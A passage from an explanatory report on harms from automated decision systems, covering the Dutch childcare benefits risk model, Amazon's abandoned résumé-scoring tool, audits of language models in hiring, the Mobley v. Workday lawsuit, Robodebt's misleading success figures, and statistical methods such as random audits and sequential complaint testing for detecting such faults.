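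### How much of the harm came from the model

By 31 December 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of 69,577 who had come forward, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The count covers parents who received childcare benefit, not their children or former partners. It could still change a little, because about 360 parents were awaiting assessment results and roughly 2,500 objections concerned whether the parent was a victim. In July 2026 the state secretary conceded in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions.

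Most recognised victims were not among the people the model had selected for a check. In January 2024, the benefits office compared the two groups and found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected were also recognised victims. That is about one in eight of the victims recognised by the end of 2025. The share was somewhat higher at the time of the comparison, when the list of victims was shorter.

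The group investigations began in 2013, when the tax authority set up a team to investigate organisations, such as childminding agencies, that it suspected of helping clients to misuse benefits. Officials could then check an agency's clients as a group, so parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used. In 2014 the model selected about two and a half times as many recipients of foreign origin as the group investigations did, and nearly five times as many of Dutch origin. The final-amount checks reached far more people than either. But the institute did not measure how much money people lost after each kind of check, so it is unclear what share of the victims came through the group investigations, or which kind of check produced the most.

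On one reading of this evidence, the model played a minor part. The false accusations began in 2004, according to DutchNews.nl, nine years before the model existed. The tax office admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because of dual nationality, which the model's citizenship indicator did not take into account. Amnesty International itself called the model a small but important aspect of the scandal.

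The benefits office's 2024 study supports this reading. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases compared 1,200 files it had selected with 1,200 from other kinds of check, and two outside professors reviewed the method and results. For childcare benefit, the comparison files came from the high-amount rule. Officials treated the model's cases no more harshly, and in some respects more carefully. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for documents, 71 of 221 in the model's group received a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 in the high-amount group. Recognised victims made up about 29 per cent of both groups, excluding a part of the sample that consisted only of victims.

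The sample also shows why 5,500 cannot be read as the number of people the model harmed. The researchers sorted the files by outcome, and at least a quarter of the people in every group were recognised victims, even when the check had raised their benefit or left it unchanged. Many of these victims must have suffered their losses in another year or through another check.

On the other reading, the model mattered because it decided who would face the strict rules. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 applications it selected. A family that nobody checked at the advance stage could make the same small mistake and keep its benefit, at least for a time. The 2024 study compared one group of checked families with another, so it did not examine this advantage. It also did not assess whether the selections or the decisions were right. The finding that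 the model's cases went no worse than those selected by the high-amount rule is not very reassuring, since that rule also selected mostly people of foreign origin.

The model's effects also lasted beyond the first check. Officials could mark a person so that every later application would go to manual review, and they did so for 233 of the 600 childcare applicants in the model's group and 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. Of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected, the office labelled 3,085, almost 12 per cent, as cases of intent or gross negligence. The study has no matching figure for the comparison group, so it is uncertain whether the model's cases received this label more often.

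In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the manual group investigations had not used the model, but four months later the state secretary corrected this. Staff had added the model's scores to the files of a screening team, which helped decide when to start such investigations and could pass the scores on to the investigators. According to the 2024 study, the accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores in joint projects had not directly led to cuts or stopped payments.

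The first reading better explains the debts. If the office had kept its rules but never built the model, other checks would still have left families owing a whole year's benefit for a small fault. If it had kept the model but recovered money in proportion, the selected families would still have faced delays and discrimination, but the family in the example would have owed €417. The second reading better explains who was harmed, though the high-amount rule and the group investigations also contributed to this.

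The victim count also gives little information about most of the applications the model selected. About 67,000 were for rent benefit, and only about 26,000 were for childcare benefit. The 43,753 victims do not include people whose rent benefit the office wrongly cut after such a check, unless they were also harmed over childcare benefit.

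## How Amazon's model learned to mark down women

The Dutch benefits office trained its model on applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, while Amazon's engineers trained theirs on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Résumés usually do not state the applicant's sex, but they contain many words that hint at it. The team taught each of its 500 models to recognise about 50,000 terms found on the résumés. One of Dastin's sources said the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

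The models lowered the score of a résumé that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score. The models gave little weight to the ability to write particular programming languages, because so many applicants had it. That left more weight on words that varied between applicants, many of which had nothing to do with engineering.

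### Why old résumés produce the penalty

Dastin does not say exactly what the models predicted. They may have estimated whether Amazon would have hired an applicant, or how closely a résumé resembled those of people it had already hired. Either could produce the penalty, but for different reasons.

Suppose a company has 10,000 old applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women, and the two groups were equally qualified. Its recruiters hired 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women. Within each sex, the words on a résumé were unrelated to one another and to who got the job.

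| Past résumés | Women | Men | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 9.0% |
| With "women's" | 400 | 0 | 20 | 5.0% |
| With "softball" | 400 | 100 | 30 | 6.0% |
| With "executed" | 200 | 2,400 | 250 | 9.6% |
| With "softball" but not "executed" | 360 | 70 | 25 | 5.8% |
| With "executed" but not "softball" | 160 | 2,370 | 245 | 9.7% |

A model trained on these records to predict hiring would mark down "women's" and mark up "executed", although neither word influenced any recruiter. Among past résumés with a given set of words, the share hired is 5 + 5p per cent, where p is the proportion that came from men. Any word that is more common on one sex's résumés changes p, and therefore the score.

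If the engineers delete "women's", a woman who captained the women's softball team still has "softball" on her résumé. If she did not write "executed", her score rises only from 5.0 to 5.8 per cent, while a man who wrote "executed" and never played softball still gets 9.7 per cent. The deletion closes less than a fifth of the gap between them. Dastin's sources said Amazon's edits gave no guarantee against the models sorting people in some other discriminatory way.

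If the recruiters had hired 10 per cent of both sexes, every row of the table would show 10 per cent. A model that predicted hiring would then have learned no penalty, however few women had applied. A male majority among the résumés would therefore not bias such a model unless past hiring decisions were also unequal.

A model that looks for people who resemble existing staff can learn to mark down women simply because most of the staff are men. With equal hiring rates for men and women, the company would have hired 800 men and 200 women, and 40 of these 1,000 people (4 per cent) would have "women's" on their résumés. If the company then searched a pool of candidates that was half women, 10 per cent of them would have the word. The model would treat the word as a bad sign because it is less common among staff than among candidates.

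Commentators have made different assumptions about how the model learned. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argued that software told to find résumés like those of a mostly male workforce is virtually certain to reproduce that workforce. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, wrote that the model had learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Both relied on Dastin's article, which attributes the bias to the predominance of men among the résumés. That explanation is sufficient only if the model looked for résumés resembling those it was trained on. Adding more women's résumés to the training data would help repair such a model, but not one that had learned from unequal decisions.

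### How much a résumé reveals

Parasurama and Sedoc used about 709,000 real résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms to test how well programs could learn to guess an applicant's sex. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills so that the programs could not simply rely on occupation. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

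A simple word-counting program scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.75 after the researchers removed names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress". A more advanced program that reads words in context scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. The researchers then deleted the words that most helped this second program. Its score fell only to 0.78 after they deleted the top 1,000, and to 0.54, close to guessing, after 40,000. They did not retrain the program after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found clues that the old one missed.

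"Wellesley", the name of a women's college, was among the words that most strongly indicated a female applicant. So were "grace" and "hopper", probably from a conference for women in computing named after the programmer Grace Hopper. Attending that conference is relevant to a software job but also reveals the applicant's sex, so deleting any mention of it removes useful information. When Parasurama and Sedoc trained a separate program to predict which applicants got a callback, they could reduce the sex signal to about 0.7 without making the predictions worse. Reducing it further made them less accurate.

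Neither "executed" nor "captured" appears among the 20 verbs that most strongly indicated a man in their data. The words that indicate gender evidently differ from one collection of résumés to another, so it is hard to list forbidden terms in advance.

### What remains unknown about Amazon's tool

Dastin gives no figures for the size of the penalty, the number of models that had it or the number of people they scored. His sources described a program for reviewing job applicants, but also one that would search the web for people worth recruiting, so some of the people marked down may never have applied.

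Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, which is compatible with the sources' account that recruiters looked at its recommendations. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list has not evaluated the people further down, but has not considered them either. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), an article in the trade magazine Recruiter, reported without naming a source that the tool was never expanded from a trial to a larger group. If so, any harm was probably small, since few recruiters would have seen the rankings.

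Seeing a ranking can influence a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a résumé-screening experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Although no victim has been identified, this makes it harder to dismiss the effect of Amazon's model on the grounds that recruiters never relied on its rankings alone.

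Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and Dastin's sources said its results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. The trade magazine listed the lack of strong candidates among many reasons for abandoning it. Fortune (2018), retelling the Reuters story, wrote that the team had decided it was impossible to stop the discrimination, a stronger claim than Dastin's sources made.

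The sources blamed poor data for the bad recommendations, and the number of terms may have made them worse. Even if none of 50,000 terms were related to hiring, about 2,500 would pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test by chance. "Almost at random" could mean that the rankings had little to do with ability, in which case the gender penalty could still have been strong, or that they had no pattern at all, in which case the penalty cannot have mattered much.

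### Why applicants could not have noticed

In the invented company, recruiters reject 95 of every 100 women and 90 of every 100 men. A rejection tells a woman almost nothing about whether she was treated differently, because a company that treated her like the men would probably have rejected her too. Telling the two hiring rates apart with the usual statistical confidence would require the outcomes of about 435 men and 435 women with similar qualifications, and only the company has those records. Robodebt recipients at least had a letter stating a sum that they could try to check against their payslips.

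American law prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude one sex, even unintentionally, but Goodman noted that people very rarely sue on these grounds over a failure to hire.

### Audits of language models

Researchers can give a system two résumés that differ in only one respect and compare the results, which applicants cannot do. Since 2023 they have increasingly tested large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, which employers now use to screen applications.

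Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts and asked 14 models for a yes or no on each. They tested 13 of the models for sex bias, using 48,048 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a man's or a woman's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, answered yes only for the man in 1,750 pairs and only for the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

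The results for race were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured names typical of White Americans by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in an experiment with real American employers. None of the newer models significantly favoured White candidates, and nine favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later adjustments to their models caused the reversal, but they did not test this. Favouring women is still discrimination, though in the opposite direction to that of Amazon's model.

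Removing names from résumés does not solve the problem. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. They kept the qualifications for each job the same and varied only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could infer sex from these details, with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 (1 is perfect). They tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its choice sometimes widened the gaps.

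Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, such as men building custom PCs and women baking pastries, so their models probably had an easier task than with ordinary résumés. Their finding matters mainly for employers who think anonymous applications are enough.

The wording of the job advert can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models that anyone can download and run. Assertive, achievement-oriented language lowered the scores these models gave to women, and language about cooperation partly reversed the effect. However, the main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's demographic group, which an ordinary résumé would not have.

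Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names in four models, across 210 résumés and 14 jobs. But when they asked a model to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail ratings did. The amount and direction of bias therefore depend on the model, the clue (such as a name) and the form of the question, so an employer cannot assume its own system is fair just because a related model passed a test.

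### Mobley v. Workday

These audits used artificial applications, but a lawsuit in California concerns software that employers use on real ones. Workday sells the software, which can compare a résumé with a job advert. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that from 2018 he applied for around 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him.

He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, in June 2021. The agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued the following February, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Some of his rejections allegedly came within hours, one of the few signs of automated screening that an applicant can see.

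Mobley's case relies on proxies. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he claims that attending a historically Black college could reveal his race, his graduation year his age, and personality tests his disability. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a model can penalise proxies without being trained to identify sex or race, though that does not show that Workday's tools penalise them.

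The court first had to decide whether a software supplier could be liable. In January 2024 it dismissed the suit but allowed Mobley to amend it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court let him proceed in July on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to its software the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim that the tools had a discriminatory effect.

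In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the legal bar for this step as low, and the ruling did not establish that the software discriminates. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law.

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they cited a Workday witness who said that more than 356 million applications were submitted through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and that there were more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

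Workday opposed the class action on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

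It also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. Most applications fail anyway, so even if a feature halved an older applicant's chances, rejection would still be the usual result in both groups. The argument that many plaintiffs cannot show that the software scored them is stronger, but that is partly because applicants can see so little of the screening process. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than eight years after Mobley's first applications and almost six after his complaint to the agency.

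## Why the operators' figures showed no fault

The operator of a decision system should be the first to notice a fault because it has records of every case, while an applicant or benefit recipient sees only their own. Amazon's engineers noticed within about a year, but the records kept by the Australian department and the Dutch benefits office made their systems seem to work better than they did. Officials took silence as proof that decisions were correct, counted recovered money as success, corrected errors one at a time without adding them up, and had accurate information only about the people they had checked.

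### Silence as proof

In May 2015, during the Robodebt pilot, Jason Ryman wrote in an email that people who chose not to get in touch "are satisfied with the information in the letter", so the department would calculate the debt. The Canberra Times reported that 58 per cent of the first 1,000 people in the pilot had not replied. Ryman later accepted before the Royal Commission that they might have had other reasons, such as never receiving the letter. The early letters gave no phone number and told people to raise problems on a website.

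Suppose the department writes to 100 people, 20 of whom owe money. Sixty per cent of those who owe money do not reply, nor do 60 per cent of those who owe nothing, and everyone who replies gets a correct result. All 20 who owe money end up with a debt. Of the 80 who owe nothing, 32 reply and clear themselves, and the other 48 get a false debt. The department records 68 debts, so about two-thirds of its suspicions would appear to be right, although 48 of those debts, or 71 per cent, are false.

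If q is the share of people who owe money and s is the share who do not reply, the share who end up with a debt is q + (1 − q)s, which is never lower than s. With 60% not replying, the department would have recorded 60 debts per 100 letters even if nobody had owed anything.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, about 80 per cent of the letters sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt once the review was complete. In early 2017, critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, and the department denied it. Both sides were arguing about the people who had cleared themselves. If 60 per cent of people stayed silent, as in the pilot, the department would get an 80 per cent debt rate even if half of the recipients owed nothing, and 30 of every 80 debts would be false. The share who stayed silent may have changed after the pilot, so this is not an estimate of how many debts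 were false, but it shows that the 80 per cent figure was weak evidence that the debts were correct.

As Commonwealth Ombudsman, Manthorpe (2021) found in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* that even when people replied, the department used averaged income for any period they had not documented. The Dutch office also treated missing documents as a fault, and it trained its model partly on the results of such checks. Some unanswered requests could therefore have become training examples of incorrect applications.

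### Money as success

Every false debt that someone paid improved Robodebt's results. If each debt in the example were A$1,000 and everybody paid, the department would collect A$68,000, of which A$48,000 was not owed. A system that found only the real debts would collect A$20,000 and look less than a third as successful.

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, praised the system as "making a major contribution to the Government's fraud and non-compliance savings goals". Scott Britton, Ryman's former manager, told the Royal Commission that the department had shifted its emphasis towards savings around 2012. According to The Canberra Times, he admitted in hindsight that the department had focused on the "volume and value" of debts. The Dutch tax authority had a similar incentive, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself.

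Robodebt did not pay for itself. The Attorney-General's Department gives the Royal Commission's figures for 2014–15 to 2021–22:

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget forecasts | 4,772 |
| Estimated actual savings | 406.196 |
| Estimated cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.391 |
| Net cost | 565.195 |

The government achieved about 8.5 per cent of the savings it had forecast, and spent roughly A$2.39 for every dollar it saved, including external advice and legal fees. InQld's *'Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion'; but no word which ministers face jail* (2023) also reports that the department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million. That money looked like a return on the scheme until the government decided in 2020 to refund it.

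The forecasts had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system also failed to replace staff as planned, and the department had to hire many short-term workers to handle enquiries. The Royal Commission found that the expected savings had been a main reason for putting the measure in the budget, although the department had not tested it adequately or consulted enough people about it. The Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts so the finance department can test them.

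The shortfall in savings was visible while the scheme was running and could have been a warning. But when a debt programme misses its savings target, officials can easily conclude that it is recovering too little, not that it is recovering money from the wrong people. In December 2016 the government announced further welfare measures whose expected savings were a significant part of its plan to balance the budget. Once it was relying on that money, stopping the scheme would have left a gap. Michael Keenan commented "We can go harder with this measure" when he approved travel bans for people with Robodebt debts in June 2018.

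### Errors corrected but never added up

People who successfully challenged a Robodebt got their own debt corrected. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled on such cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts. If that share applies to the 525,648 averaged debts that Manthorpe reported, the tribunal dealt with about 260. The department had no system for identifying rulings that affected other debts, and its chief counsel accepted that she had failed to set up a way to monitor the legal issues the rulings raised.

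The department dealt with recipients' deaths in the same way. The Royal Commission found that a death may have led to a review of that case, but not of how the departments raised debts. One investigation, which the minister had requested, superficially examined whether staff had followed procedure, so it could not detect a fault in the procedure itself.

The department did not record which debts relied on averaging. After the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, staff had to identify the existing ones by hand, looking for signs such as identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. By May 2020 the government had put the number of averaged debts at about 470,000. By August the number was 525,648, or roughly 70 per cent of all debts under the programme. Staff had found more than 97,000 of these only after widening the search to groups of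 cases they had at first left out.

The agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. It told Manthorpe that its software could not easily freeze only the debts from this programme. Manthorpe concluded that a reliable marker on each file would have reduced the work and the harm, and would have let the department see what proportion of its debts relied on averaging.

Without such a marker, nobody could reliably say how accurate the debts were. Yet on 31 July 2019 Stuart Robert, then the responsible minister, said on television that 99.2 per cent of cases had produced a correct debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a transcript of an answer his political opponents gave in parliament. The Royal Commission found that he had cited statistics he knew could not be right. The New Daily (2023) reported his explanation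 that a dutiful cabinet minister defends the government's policy even if he privately doubts it.

Other organisations make the same mistake with complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes many reporting systems that do not deliberately combine the reports they receive and appear to have had little effect beyond the individual cases. In vaccine safety monitoring, by contrast, analysts look for an unusual number of similar reports, because a single report of an illness after a vaccination proves little.

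### Outcomes known only for the people checked

An operator that adds up its errors can still reach the wrong conclusion if it checks some people more than others. This problem is called selective labels, and Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. They found that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients have the further examination that shows whether they are ill.

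Courts have the same difficulty. Some judges use software that predicts whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial if released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that the records show this outcome only for defendants whom a judge released.

Suppose a benefits office deals with two groups of 1,000 people, and 5 per cent of each group make an error. The office checks a random 10 per cent of group A and a random 5 per cent of group B.

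| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with an error | 50 | 50 |
| People checked | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found | 5 | 2.5 |
| Errors found per 1,000 people on file | 5 | 2.5 |
| Errors found per 100 people checked | 5 | 5 |

If the office assumes that everyone it has not checked made no errors, group A appears to make twice as many errors as group B. A model trained on these records will learn a difference that does not exist. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 for people who were checked and 0 for everyone else. An unchecked error is therefore recorded as 0, the same as a correct application.

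The office might then divide its 150 checks according to the errors it has found. Group A has two-thirds of them, so it gets 100 checks and group B gets 50, as before. The records will show the same false difference every year the office does this. If the office instead spends all 150 checks on the group with the higher score, it will find 7.5 errors in group A and none in group B, and the difference will look even more certain.

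Training only on the people who were checked solves the problem in this example, since the last row of the table is the same for both groups. This works only because the checks were random. Suppose the office had checked 50 people in group B, all after tip-offs, and found 10 errors. The error rate among those checked would be 20 per cent, against 5 per cent for group A, and the model would treat group B as four times as risky.

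Statistical corrections for uneven checking usually assume that everyone had some chance of being examined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people whom decision-makers find easy to clear never appear in the data. Officials may also choose someone for reasons that are not in the records, and the corrections cannot account for those.

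The Dutch office trained its model on applications that officials had checked, so it did not count unchecked people as correct. Random selection is the right way to avoid a skewed sample, but the office had chosen only some of those applications at random. The early examples could therefore have overstated how often people without Dutch nationality made errors, which may be why the citizenship indicator later stopped being useful. Their real error rate may also have fallen.

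Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications the model selected. Without the same figure for a random sample of applications checked equally strictly, the office could not tell whether this high rate meant the model worked well. If officials had also reduced or stopped the benefit in half of the random sample, the model would have been only a little better than random selection.

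Employers have even less evidence, because a company can see how well the people it hired do their jobs but not how the people it rejected would have done.

### How small an audit would have been enough

In a random audit, staff choose cases by chance, regardless of scores, suspicions or complaints. For Robodebt, they could have drawn debts from the department's list and recalculated each one from payslips or employers' records. If one debt in five was false, the chance that 14 randomly chosen debts were all correct would be 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4 per cent. An audit of 14 debts would therefore very probably have found at least one false debt.

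The rarer the false debts, the larger the sample needed to find one. If p is the share of debts that are false, the sample must contain about ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) debts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which is roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| Share of debts that are false | Debts to audit for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

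Every large system makes some mistakes, so one false debt would not have been enough reason to stop this one. The department would have needed to know what share of its debts were false. The usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the expected share and m is the margin of error. If about 20 per cent of debts were false, auditing 246 debts at random would estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points, and auditing 1,537 to within 2 points. The sample sizes would be almost the same for 10,000 debts as for 500,000.

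According to Manthorpe, officers investigated about 20,000 high-risk files a year by hand before Robodebt. Auditing 246 debts would have taken little more than 1 per cent of that work. The department still had the legal power to ask employers for records, though it now used that power only in limited circumstances. Auditors could have used it to check the debts of people who had never replied.

The auditors would have needed evidence from outside the system, because repeating the averaging would have shown nearly every debt to be correct. The department had made a proper comparison with manual calculations in 2014, and the results gave it a strong reason to audit the scheme from the first month. Unlike the 2014 exercise, regular audits would have measured the debts that people were actually being told to pay.

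### Comparing selection rates between groups

An operator can test whether a system treats groups differently by comparing the share of each group that the system selects, even without knowing which decisions were right. In 1978 American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence that the procedure disadvantages that group. In the invented company whose recruiters hired 10 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women, the women's rate is 50 per cent of the men's, well below the limit.

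The rule is less clear when being selected is a bad outcome. In 2014 the Dutch model selected 2.69 per cent of recipients of foreign origin for a check and 0.33 per cent of those of Dutch origin. If the test compares the shares who were not selected, 97.31 and 99.67 per cent, the ratio is 0.98 and the model passes easily. If it compares the shares who were selected, the ratio is only 0.12. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that recipients of foreign origin were selected about eight times as often. For rare and harmful decisions, an operator should compare the rates of harm.

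The Dutch office could have done this without an audit, because it had a record of every selection and knew which applicants had Dutch nationality. A random sample of about 500 people from each group would usually have been enough to show a gap as wide as the one in 2014.

The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If an employer hires 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. When the numbers are very large, a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real disadvantage for thousands of people. An operator can use the test to decide where to investigate, but an unequal rate does not show why the groups differ. Low income may explain some of the Dutch gap, for example.

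### Testing complaints as they arrive

An operator that repeats a test every month also becomes more likely to raise a false alarm. A single conventional test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of raising one when nothing is wrong. If the operator tests the same growing body of data ten times at regular intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent, and if it goes on testing for ever, it is certain to get one eventually. Sequential testing avoids this by setting a threshold that covers all the tests together, so the operator can look at the data as often as it likes.

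One way to do this is to keep a running score. Suppose an office will tolerate 5 per cent of its debts being false and wants to test whether the share is actually 20 per cent. It starts with a score of 1 and audits debts one by one. A false debt is four times as likely at the higher rate (0.20 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the score by 4. A correct debt multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84.

If the true rate is 5 per cent, the score stays at 1 on average, since 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, a score that never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The office can therefore raise the alarm at 20 with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, however long it continues. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the score will reach 20 after roughly 25 debts on average.

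*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of this kind to find patterns in complaints. It compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who has dealt with the system. A group that makes up 10 per cent of recipients and 30 per cent of complaints is over-represented by a factor of three. The operator chooses the factor that should trigger an alarm, and each new complaint raises or lowers a score for every group. Testing more groups increases the chance of a false alarm, so the score needed for an alarm rises with the number of groups. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent risk of any false alarm, one of the paper's tests requires a score of 290, instead of the 10 needed for a single group.

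Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccinations. With the alarm set at a factor of two, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. An approximate test, which protects less strictly against false alarms, would have flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. Dai and colleagues ran the tests afterwards and already knew which illness to look for. They suggest that someone running the tests at the time might have found the pattern from less data than the original researchers used.

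Their second example was closer to the cases in this report. An earlier analysis of 2019 data found that American lenders refused mortgages more often to some racial groups, even among applicants with low debts relative to their income. Dai and colleagues took the data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by sex, race and age. No complaints existed, so they simulated them under three assumptions: that financially healthy people were most likely to complain, that everyone who was refused a loan complained, or that people in financial difficulty were most likely to complain.

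With the alarm set at a factor of 1.2, the test needed 403 to 638 complaints on average to flag a group, depending on who complained. The first group it flagged had been unfairly refused loans about 65 to 70 per cent more often than average. At a factor of 1.8, the test needed 4,629 to 16,425 complaints. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their method allows without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

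The choice of test also mattered. In one setting, where people in financial difficulty complained most, the approximate test raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints. The first group it identified did complain unusually often, but the lenders had harmed that group only about 5 per cent more than average.

To estimate harm from complaints, an operator must assume something about how likely each group is to complain. Suppose no group is more than 25 per cent likelier than average to complain about a given amount of harm. If a group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The operator cannot check the 25 per cent assumption from the complaints alone.

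This kind of test would have suited Robodebt in one respect, because students whose work and study fell in different halves of the tax year were especially exposed to false debts and would probably have been over-represented among the people who complained. But a test that compares groups would miss a fault that harmed all of them equally, and the department would have needed the random audit to find one.

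### Harms that these tests miss

Audits of reasonable size miss very rare harms. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a harm that affects one person in 10,000, staff would have to examine about 30,000 cases. The Royal Commission knew of three deaths that appeared to be linked to Robodebt, among about 433,000 people with debts. A sample large enough to measure the share of false debts would almost certainly have included none of the three. When a harm is this rare and severe, a single case should be enough to start an investigation of the whole system.

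Small groups are also harder to protect. When a small and a large group are harmed equally, the sequential tests of Dai and colleagues will usually identify the larger one first.

An operator cannot compare groups that it cannot identify. The American vaccine reports did not record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could test only by age and sex. A company that never asks applicants for their sex would have to guess it from names or other clues. An agency that deletes sensitive information to prevent discrimination may also become unable to detect it, while proxies such as the age of a citizen service number still affect the scores.

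Complaint figures miss people who are harmed but do not complain. Someone who believes an official letter will often just pay, and an applicant who does not know that software ranked them may not know there is anything to complain about. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of recipients and is harmed at twice the rate of everyone else, but its members are half as likely to report the harm. They will make 10 per cent of the complaints, the same as their share of recipients, so comparing complaint rates between groups will show nothing unusual. An audit of randomly selected cases would still include people who did not complain.

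## What happened to the warnings

People repeatedly told the operators of Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system that the systems were flawed, although the operators' records made them look sound. Policy officials, government lawyers, tribunal members and consultants all gave warnings about Robodebt, and most of those warnings reached someone who could have acted.

### How the legal objection disappeared in 2015

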